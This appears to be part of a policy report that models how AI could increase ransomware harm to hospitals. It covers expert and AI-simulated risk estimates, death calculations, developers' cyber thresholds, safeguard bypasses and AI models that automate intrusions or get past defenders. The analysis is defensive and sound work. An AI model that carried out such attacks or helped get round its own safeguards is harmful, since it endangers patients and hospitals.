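The researchers first estimated each factor for a world in which AI gives attackers no useful help. Their main ransomware scenario has groups of about ten people, each group with around $1 million to spend, attacking companies with 75 to 250 employees. They assumed there are 700 ransomware affiliates worldwide, then filtered them by size, choice of victim and method, which left about ten groups. Each group makes about 200 attempts a year, 6.4% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim about $0.8 million. That gives 128 successful attacks and a loss of $102 million a year.

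The 6.4% success rate comes from multiplying the probabilities of nine steps, each of which the researchers judged to have a 50% to 90% chance of working. Nobody has measured the rate directly, because criminals don't publish their failures. The figure of 200 attempts is also partly a guess. The researchers chose it after looking at three estimates, two of which assume that roughly one attempt in ten succeeds. The number of attempts and the success rate are therefore not independent pieces of evidence.

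To add AI, the researchers link each factor to an AI model's test scores, using a method described in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). They rank the tasks in a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) by difficulty. They then ask security experts to suppose that a given task is the hardest one a model can reliably solve, and to estimate the factor for criminals who have that model. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies between those two. The experts discuss their answers as a group and then estimate again.

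A computer simulation combines the answers. It picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. Using one expert at a time keeps a pessimist's high estimates together, which makes the spread of totals more realistic. The spread shows how unsure the experts are about an average year, not how much individual years might vary, so a year with another WannaCry could fall well outside it.

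The two benchmarks are Cybench, a set of 40 exercises from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, a set of real software flaws that companies had paid outsiders to find. The researchers compared a world without AI to two levels of AI capability. The first was the best available in late 2025, when the leading models solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. The second was a hypothetical model that could solve every task in both.

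### Small companies and large ones

The researchers questioned human experts about only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. This cost $10,000 and took eight weeks, according to SaferAI's later summary, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*. For the other eight scenarios, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five kinds of security specialist and answer the same questions. They also had these simulated experts assess the small-company scenario, with the following results. Brackets show the 5th to 95th percentile range.

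| Ransomware against small companies | Without AI | AI of late 2025 | AI that solves both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 (1 to 40) | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 (75 to 500) | 215 (71 to 588) | 250 (72 to 712) |
| Chance of success, from the most likely values | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Successful attacks per year, from the most likely values | 128 | about 280 | about 620 |
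| Simulated loss per year | – | $103m ($9m to $1.7bn) | $196m ($30m to $2.9bn) |

The $103 million and the original $102 million were calculated differently, so their similarity doesn't mean that the AI of late 2025 made no difference. The $102 million is the product of the most likely values of each factor. The $103 million is the peak of a simulated distribution, which can be far below that product when several factors are uncertain. The two rows calculated from the most likely values ignore the ranges, but they use the same method for all three columns. In those rows, successful attacks rise 2.2-fold with the AI of late 2025 and almost fivefold with AI that solves both benchmarks.

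At the late-2025 level, most of this increase comes from a higher chance of success. At the higher level, growth in the number of groups also contributes substantially, and attempts per group still contribute least. Murray and colleagues found that no single factor dominated across all nine scenarios, though attempts per group was never the largest contributor.

With the AI of late 2025, the top of the range of losses is about 200 times the bottom. In the table's scenario, the chance of success varies more than any other factor, from 0.4% to 15% in the simulation, a 34-fold difference. The number of groups varies 16-fold and attempts vary 8-fold. But the researchers' formal analysis of all the scenarios found that the four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty in the total, so better data on one of them would not make the forecast precise.

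In the second ransomware scenario, the same kind of criminals attack better-defended companies with revenue of $250 million to $1 billion. AI hardly changes the number of groups that attack these companies, and it increases their successful attacks only modestly. With the AI of late 2025, the expected loss is lower than without AI.

The fall is partly an artefact of how the averages were calculated. The simulated experts did think that AI tools could mislead skilled criminals or slow them down. But they also gave narrower ranges than the researchers had used for the world without AI, and that alone can lower an average. The model calculates the average of a quantity as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. If the lowest value is 0, the most likely 10 and the highest 50, the average is 15. Narrowing the range to between 5 and 15 lowers the average to 10, even though the most likely value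 is still 10. No human panel estimated the large-company scenario, so it is hard to tell how much of the contrast between small and large companies is real.

Hospitals have features of both scenarios. Attacked American hospitals had average revenue of $361 million, which would make them large companies. But nearly all hospitals run some software that its maker no longer supports, so their defences may be closer to those of small companies. A hospital with 25 beds probably resembles the small companies in both revenue and defences. If the contrast between the scenarios is real, AI would increase successful attacks on hospitals like that first.

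### How far to trust the experts

The researchers approached 43 security specialists, and nine agreed to take part. The nine disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of groups, than about probabilities. Their estimates of quantities also spread further apart as the hypothetical AI became more capable.

Experts whose estimates are far from the group's should be less certain of them. Murray and colleagues checked whether this was so by correlating the width of each expert's ranges with the distance of their best guesses from the group average. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged only 0.38, so some experts were confident even though their estimates were far from the average. One gave a value three times lower than the figure for a world without AI, and another gave the same answer at every level of AI ability.

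Some of the disagreement was about criminals rather than AI, so testing AI models can't settle it. Several experts doubted that AI would bring in many new groups, because the main obstacle to becoming an affiliate isn't technical. One ransomware developer demanded a deposit of one bitcoin, and victims are more likely to take a threat seriously if they recognise the name behind it. Others replied that newcomers could reuse old ransomware without becoming affiliates. The experts also disagreed about whether existing gangs would want to make many more attempts, since that might attract the police.

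The simulated experts' probability estimates differed from the human experts' by only 6% on average. But the simulated experts' estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the human panel predicted far larger increases in total losses, in some cases more than ten times as large. The human average lies above the middle half of the estimates, so a few very high answers account for much of this gap. The table therefore shows the more cautious results.

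The researchers also tested whether their reviewers were paying attention by secretly falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity expert. The expert objected to all three, which suggests that this reviewer was paying attention but doesn't show that the other nine probabilities were right.

*Quantitative AI risk assessment* acknowledges that its model has not yet been checked against real incidents. Hospital data allow a rough check. If the 2.2-fold increase had already reached American hospitals, the number of attacks disrupting care should have risen sharply, but it was flat in 2025 and had probably not doubled by September 2026. This is a good reason not to use the multiplier as a forecast for hospitals, but it does not refute the model, which assumes that every attacker makes full use of AI, that safeguards never stop them and that defences stay the same.

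### What the benchmarks leave out

Neither benchmark has a live network to cross or a security team to avoid, and neither tests persuasion. The researchers used Cybench scores for ransom negotiations because its cryptography exercises might give some indication of how well criminals could lock a victim's data. They admit that this is a poor fit.

The 2026 models are also more capable than the paper's state of the art. That level was based on Claude Sonnet 4.5's Cybench score, and later models such as Mythos Preview and GPT-6.2 Astra have completed whole cyber ranges without help. Success on a range can't be converted into a benchmark score, but these models are clearly far beyond the late-2025 column. They may also be beyond the last column, the highest capability level for which the experts gave estimates, because a model could solve every separate exercise and still be unable to carry out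 a long attack.

A critic commenting on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* doubted that benchmark scores were much use for judging the likely impact of Mythos Preview. He would rather describe a model to experts in full and ask them directly how much damage to expect. They could then account for effects that the multiplication leaves out, such as more gangs joining in when attacks pay well, or companies improving their defences as losses mount. SaferAI replied that experts asked a broad question may each imagine a different scenario, whereas narrow questions make it possible to see where they disagree. It agreed that relying on two benchmarks was probably the main limitation, and it plans to add evidence from cyber ranges and incident records.

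The critic is probably right about forecasting the total. But separate factors are more useful for studying hospitals, because researchers can then replace the damage in dollars with harm to patients. Human uplift studies, such as *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), could replace some of the guesses about the other factors, though only for models that already exist.

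### A worked hospital example

The calculation below is illustrative. It covers only fee-for-service Medicare patients who are already in a hospital when a ransomware attack begins, because the best mortality estimate is for that group.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks per year | 12 | Measured: 74 attacks in the Medicare study over six years |
| Share that disrupt care | 1 | Set to 1, because the mortality estimate already includes attacks that disrupted little |
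| Patients exposed per attack | 75 | Inferred: about 33 patients in each of 2.2 hospitals, rounded |
| Added risk of death | 1.3 percentage points | Measured, with a range of about 0.4 to 2.3 |

The 1.3 points in the second input are an average over all the attacks in the study, including those that did little harm. About three quarters of known attacks on hospitals disrupt care, but multiplying by 0.75 to account for this would discount for the low-harm attacks twice.

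The result is 12 × 1 × 75 × 0.013, or about 12 extra deaths a year. Uncertainty in the added risk alone gives a range of 4 to 21 deaths. The three variations below all start from the estimate of 12.

**(a) Twice as many attacks.** With 24 attacks a year, extra deaths double to about 23. The doubling of attacks is an assumption, though it is close to the 2.2-fold increase for small companies with the AI of late 2025. The calculation also assumes that the additional attacks hit similar hospitals and cause similar outages. If they hit mostly hospitals with 10 or 25 beds, each attack would expose far fewer inpatients, and inpatient deaths would rise by much less.

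**(b) The same number of attacks, all of them severe.** An earlier manuscript of the Medicare study analysed 31 severe attacks separately. Their added risk was 1.5 to 1.7 times the manuscript's average for all attacks. Applying that ratio to the published average of 1.3 points gives 2.0 to 2.2 points, or 18 to 20 deaths a year. The ratio is needed because comparing the manuscript's lower figure for severe attacks, 1.28 points, directly with the published average would wrongly suggest that severity makes no difference.

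The increase is smaller than in (a) partly because 31 of the 74 attacks were already severe, so attackers have limited room to make the average worse. The ratio is also very uncertain. But future attacks could be worse than any in the subgroup. One argument in the expert workshop was that AI might lead to "nastier" ransomware that threatens patients to extract a larger payment. To match the effect of doubling the number of attacks, the added risk would have to reach 2.6 points.

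**(c) The same number of hospitals, but several neighbours at once.** Twelve attacks a year at 2.2 hospitals each affect about 26 hospitals. Suppose the same 26 hospitals fail in groups of four neighbours instead of far apart. Estimated deaths among patients already admitted stay at about 12, but some emergency patients no longer have a working hospital nearby with room for them.

Nobody has measured how many of those patients would die. The San Diego studies come closest, but they cover one attack and very few cardiac arrests. Any total for (c) therefore depends on an assumed multiplier.

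In the invented region of ten hospitals used earlier, losing four of them left 140 emergency patients a day with nowhere to go. If each outage lasted 15.8 days, the measured average for disruptions in healthcare, six or seven such groups of hospitals would leave about 14,000 patients a year with nowhere to go. The risk to these patients is unknown, but for (c) to cause as many deaths as (a), about one in 1,200 of them would have to die as a result.

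| Assumed added risk for patients with nowhere to go | Extra deaths among them | Total per year in (c) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percentage points | 1 | 13 |
| 0.1 percentage points | 14 | 26 |
| 1 percentage point | 144 | 156 |

Most people who visit an emergency department are not in danger of dying, which makes the smaller risks at the top of the table more likely. But the 14,000 would include people with strokes, sepsis and serious injuries, so an average risk of one in 1,200 is still plausible. The comparison also favours (c) somewhat, because these patients are of all ages, whereas the 12 deaths cover only fee-for-service Medicare patients. The 14,000 depends heavily on how many extra patients the other hospitals can take. If each could take 35 a day instead of ten, the six remaining hospitals could absorb all 200, and clustering would add no deaths of this kind.

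*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, is the closest published model of an attack that hits many victims at once. It considers malware that spreads by itself, as WannaCry did. GovAI asked a small group of security experts and successful forecasters what would happen if AI made the hardest part of creating such malware widely available. Their median estimate of the expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. That multiplier can't supply the number missing from (c), because it measures money lost across the whole economy. The missing number would have to come from a region where several hospitals were down at the same time, with a count of everyone who needed emergency care there, including those who died before reaching a hospital.

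## Which AI capability thresholds would matter for hospitals

Many AI developers publish capability thresholds and promise extra protection once a model reaches one, but they don't forecast hospital deaths before they release a model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve companies' policies on such thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, says in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that all its members list advanced cyber threats as a key risk, but that thresholds for these threats can be hard to set. Most of these thresholds fit hospitals poorly because the companies wrote them for much larger disasters.

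### The thresholds that developers use

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels of hacking ability, High and Critical.

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI has to do | Models OpenAI has placed there |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Remove bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | Protect the model from theft, and have strong safeguards against misuse before release | The first in February 2026; later GPT-5.6 Sol |
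| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from one broad goal | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |

OpenAI is cautious about deciding when a model has reached a capability level. In December 2025 it was already planning as though every new model might reach the High level, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Its models' score on a hacking exercise had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November.

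The Critical threshold delayed GPT-6 Astra but did not stop its release. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August 2026 that the company could no longer rule out that the model had reached this level. OpenAI paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes how the company released the model less than four weeks later, after concluding that its safeguards reduced the risk enough. It initially limited the most advanced hacking functions to a group of testers. OpenAI also plans to revise the framework, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), so the levels in the table may soon change.

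Anthropic's main policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has no threshold for hacking. The version that took effect in July lists four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that might sabotage their users, and one for automated research. The policy covers "catastrophic" risks, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. But one commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that hacking caused more of the changes in that month's risk report than anything else, although it had no chapter or rating of its own. Anthropic also has a separate framework, written to comply with Californian law, that sorts models into tiers for cyber offence.

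Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, had a threshold that suited hospitals almost exactly, for models that could fully automate opportunistic attacks on organisations with limited security. Version 3.0, from September 2025, instead has a threshold for models that give enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) describes the company's thresholds as qualitative and likely to change.

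Under Meta's 2025 framework, the company would release a model if its risk is moderate, withhold it if the risk is high and stop developing it if the risk is critical. The Future of Life Institute notes that the risk is critical only if the model could "uniquely enable" one of Meta's threat scenarios. The risk is high if the model gives significant help with a scenario but doesn't uniquely enable it. The scenarios include a fully automated takeover of a company network with up-to-date software and good defences, which few hospitals have.

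Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had kept to its policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria, many borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the best, Anthropic's, was 34%. The scores cover written commitments, so a company might behave better or worse than its score suggests. No company reached 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and the thresholds often used words like "severe" without a measurable definition.

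### Would they register more attacks on ordinary hospitals?

OpenAI's High level comes closest to a threshold that would matter for hospitals. The harm it is meant to prevent includes an increase in existing kinds of attack, such as a doubling of ransomware attacks on hospitals. But the part of its definition about carrying out whole attacks applies to "reasonably hardened targets". A model that could take over only badly defended networks, like those at many small hospitals, would not meet that part. In May 2025 the NCSC predicted that AI would almost certainly increase attacks on systems that lack security updates. If the harm grows this way, it could start before a model reaches High.

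The other thresholds would mostly apply to rarer, more sophisticated attacks. OpenAI's Critical level and Meta's scenario both require success against good defences. Google DeepMind's current level could cover either these attacks or simpler, more common ones, depending on what the company counts as severe. A steady rise in attacks on 25-bed hospitals would probably not meet any of these thresholds.

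The harm OpenAI has in mind is also far greater than what one hospital attack causes. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI set a lower threshold in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European law. The systemic risks in that framework include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, from a single incident.

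Ransomware could kill more than 50 people a year without meeting that lower threshold. In the earlier hospital calculation, an average attack led to about one extra death among the Medicare patients included. At that rate, criminals would have to add about 51 attacks a year to the existing 12 to cause another 50 deaths, but each attack would be a separate incident with about one death.

A single attack on many hospitals, by contrast, could cause an incident of the size OpenAI worries about. If each hospital has about 33 Medicare patients and an outage raises their risk of death by 1.3 percentage points, an outage at 117 hospitals would cause 50 extra deaths. The attack of May 2024 took health records offline at roughly 140 hospitals. This doesn't show that the attack killed 50 people, since the average effect may not apply to it.

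OpenAI's examples for its lowest tier include help with coordinated campaigns against several organisations, provided the methods are already known. That could describe much of ordinary ransomware. OpenAI may still refuse such requests or ban the user, but a model that gave this help would not have crossed a threshold that called for stronger protection.

### Five thresholds defined by harm to hospitals

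No developer uses the five thresholds in this table, which start from what would change for hospitals. They need not arrive in this order.

| Threshold | Factor of harm it would change | Reached by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| A person with little skill can do an affiliate's work | Number of attempts | Unclear |
| A model alone can take over a weakly defended network for far less than a likely ransom | Number of attempts, and the share that disrupt care | In simulations, yes, if the model starts inside the network |
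| A model succeeds against a live network while people respond | Share of attempts that disrupt care | Partly |
| Such ability is available without working safeguards | Number of attempts | For weakly defended networks, probably |
| One attacker can use AI to disrupt many hospitals or a shared supplier at once | Patients exposed, and their added risk | No public case |

### A novice doing an affiliate's work

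If people with no technical background could do an affiliate's job, many more might try. There is public evidence for only parts of this scenario. The unskilled seller who wrote ransomware with Claude's help is not known to have attacked anyone with it, and the people who used AI to solve hard simulated networks were government testers.

More novice attackers might not mean many more disrupted hospitals. They would probably do best against the weakest networks, so small hospitals would see the increase first, and each attack would affect fewer patients. But outages could last longer if a beginner's ransomware damaged files so badly that even the attacker could not restore them.

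A controlled trial comparing novices with and without AI help as they attempt a full attack in a cyber range would provide strong evidence of whether models have reached this threshold. If police began to arrest ransomware attackers with no history of hacking and no skilled partners, that would show that a positive result also applies outside the laboratory.

### Taking over a weakly defended network cheaply

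This threshold concerns the labour that limits how many networks a gang can try to attack. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) has a similar tier, though METR wrote it as a template for companies and does not recommend it as sufficient. A model reaches the tier if it can carry out damaging attacks at no greater cost than human experts. METR's proposed test is whether the model can solve half of the hacking challenges that take a typical expert eight hours. The best models could probably pass that test by spring 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt.

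Criminals care more about how the model's cost compares with the likely ransom than with an expert's wages, and the ransom comparison favours the model even more. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardest range cost $168. The smallest demand reported in the 2025 extortion campaign was $75,000, about 450 times as much. Taking over weakly defended networks should cost even less.

The main gap in the evidence is the start of an attack, which AISI's ranges have not properly tested. Sysdig reported an automated attack which suggests that models can carry out every stage against some real victims, but it is only one case. Testing models on varied ranges that resemble small hospitals, with old equipment and the model starting outside the network, would measure the success rate and the cost per success. If each success cost a few thousand dollars, small hospitals would have little reason to think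 they are too poor to be worth attacking.

### Succeeding while defenders respond

If AI models could get past defenders who are watching for them, more ransomware attempts would disrupt hospitals, including large ones whose security teams now give them some protection.

The best evidence so far, the Hugging Face intrusion, is mixed. The models reached real internal systems, but the company's staff cut off their access. Fortune (2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model played a key role and that OpenAI has since deactivated it. The intrusion involved GPT-5.6 Sol but not GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI considers more capable. It is reasonable to expect Astra to do better against the same defenders, but nobody has published such a test.

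OpenAI's Critical rating does not settle whether Astra could evade the people defending a network. In the expert tests OpenAI described in September, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. But a security team can still notice what an intruder does after using an unknown flaw.

An exercise in which a security team defends a copy of a hospital network would be much more informative. Researchers could count how often a model reached the systems that patients need before the team removed it, then repeat the exercise with a typical hospital's night-time staffing. Many hospitals should not wait for the result, because a model does not need to be able to outpace a security team if nobody is watching the network at night.

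### Capability without working safeguards

Criminals can attempt more attacks once they can run a capable model freely. They probably already can for attacks on weakly defended networks, since the open-weight Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. One success is weak evidence, but a gang with many targets can tolerate nine failures in ten. For better-defended networks, the NCSC's forecast points to 2027.

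Closed models are harder to judge, because companies have no agreed way to describe how badly a safeguard has failed. Anthropic explains in a proposal for rating jailbreaks that some unlock only minor misbehaviour while others make a model much more dangerous, so a hospital can learn very little from a report that someone has "jailbroken" a model. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public services at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, but it reached that view by testing its own product after the event. The NCSC expects skilled criminals to focus on bypassing safeguards and then sell the result as a service, so one good bypass could reach many buyers.

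This is the easiest of the five thresholds to monitor. Government institutes can test each important open-weight model on the same ranges soon after its release and publish the result, as the British and American institutes did for Kimi K3. Hospitals would then know roughly when safeguards had stopped protecting them. They might have little time to react. Cyber agencies jointly warned in June 2026 that assumptions about this risk can become outdated "in months, not years", Computer Weekly reported, and hospitals replace scanners far less often than that.

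A developer's own thresholds are a weak defence for hospitals because they don't bind its competitors. Competitors' releases can even loosen them. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure a model's risk relative to what competitors already offer, and they warn that this could weaken standards collectively. If one company publishes a model that can attack small hospitals, the next can truthfully argue that its own release adds little risk.

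### Many hospitals at once

WannaCry and the attack on Change Healthcare each disrupted many hospitals at once, without the help of AI. AI would cross the threshold if it made such attacks more frequent, or made them possible against hospitals that don't share software or a supplier. Each attack would then expose more patients, and the added risk to those patients would be greater if neighbouring hospitals failed together.

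No attacker is publicly known to have used AI to shut down several hospitals at once, though criminals using AI have done part of what that would take. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliate stole data from about 200 customers of a software supplier, but we don't know whether the attacker could have disrupted those customers instead.

Two kinds of event would show that AI had crossed a threshold that matters for hospitals. Investigators might trace simultaneous outages at hospitals with different owners and suppliers to one small group using AI agents. Or they might find that AI had carried out most of an attack that stopped a laboratory or a records company from serving its hospitals. Either event would deserve far more attention than another benchmark record. These are also the hospital scenarios most likely to meet OpenAI's threshold of 50 deaths in one incident.

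### Is hacking skill what limits attacks?

All five thresholds assume that criminals would attack more hospitals if they were better at hacking or had to do less of it themselves. But other things may limit the number of attacks, since ransomware is a business and breaking in is not necessarily its hardest part.

Ransomware gangs now have much more trouble getting paid. Coveware, which helps victims deal with the gangs, reported that 23% of the victims it advised paid in the third quarter of 2025, compared with 85% in early 2019. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, estimated that all victims together paid $814 million in 2024, down from $1.25 billion in 2023. A model that breaks into networks faster doesn't make a hospital with good backups more likely to pay.

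The gang must then turn the money into something it can spend. Most cryptocurrency payments leave a public record, so criminals depend on intermediaries to disguise where the money came from, and each one takes a cut and might cooperate with the police. In February 2024, police from several countries took over the servers of LockBit, then the most active ransomware group. Operations like that also damage trust between criminals, because any partner might be working for the police. Newcomers without contacts or a reputation have the most difficulty.

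Some gangs also avoid hospitals, or claim to, but this gives hospitals little protection. The group that claimed the attack on the University of New Mexico's hospitals posted apologies afterwards. After the FBI disrupted ALPHV BlackCat in December 2023, the gang's administrator encouraged affiliates to attack hospitals. American agencies reported in February 2024 that healthcare had since become the most common sector among the nearly 70 victims whose data the group had leaked. One of its affiliates attacked Change Healthcare that month. Police action can evidently make a gang more dangerous to patients for a time, even if it reduces the gang's income.

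The evidence so far supports the view that attackers' skill is not the main limit on hospital attacks. The number of attacks known to disrupt American hospitals stayed flat in 2025, even though AI models improved greatly.

However, most of these limits apply after a successful attack, and AI lowers the cost of trying. An attack is worth attempting if its chance of success, multiplied by the chance of payment and the size of the payment, exceeds its cost. Coveware's average payment in late 2025 was about $377,000. Since 23% of victims paid, a successful attack brought in about $87,000 on average, before the gang shared or laundered any of it. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attempt costs $5,000 in a skilled person's time, or $500 if a model does the work.

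| | Average income per successful attack | Success rate needed at $5,000 per attempt | Success rate needed at $500 per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% of victims pay $377,000 | $87,000 | 5.8% | 0.6% |
| Half as many pay | $43,000 | 11.5% | 1.2% |
| 23% of small victims pay $20,000 | $4,600 | Never worthwhile | 10.9% |

A gang using the cheaper method could fail far more often and still make money. Halving the payment rate would not offset the saving. The last row matters most for rural hospitals. With skilled labour at $5,000 an attempt, the gang would lose money on victims who could pay only $20,000, even if every attack succeeded. At $500 an attempt, one success in nine would be enough to avoid a loss.

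These figures somewhat overstate what an attacker would earn. Coveware's clients are organisations that sought professional help, and a few very large payments raise the average. The gang must also negotiate with each victim who pays and launder the money, and thousands of failed attempts would give defenders and police more chances to notice it. This work and risk limit how much money criminals can make. They do much less to limit how many hospitals lose their systems, and an outage harms patients whether or not anyone pays. In 2024, total payments fell by about a third, but Emsisoft's count of attacked American health systems nearly doubled.

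So the objection explains the past better than it supports expecting the number of attacks to stay flat. The cost of a long automated attack fell to a few hundred dollars only in 2026, and criminals can't yet use the best models freely. If money and trust are still the real limits once criminals can use those models freely, the number of disrupted hospitals should stay near one a month. If labour was the limit, attacks should spread to smaller hospitals, demands should shrink, a smaller share of victims should pay, and more victims should lose their systems. The Health Management Academy's count would show part of that change, but researchers would also need the size of each hospital and of each demand, which victims rarely publish.
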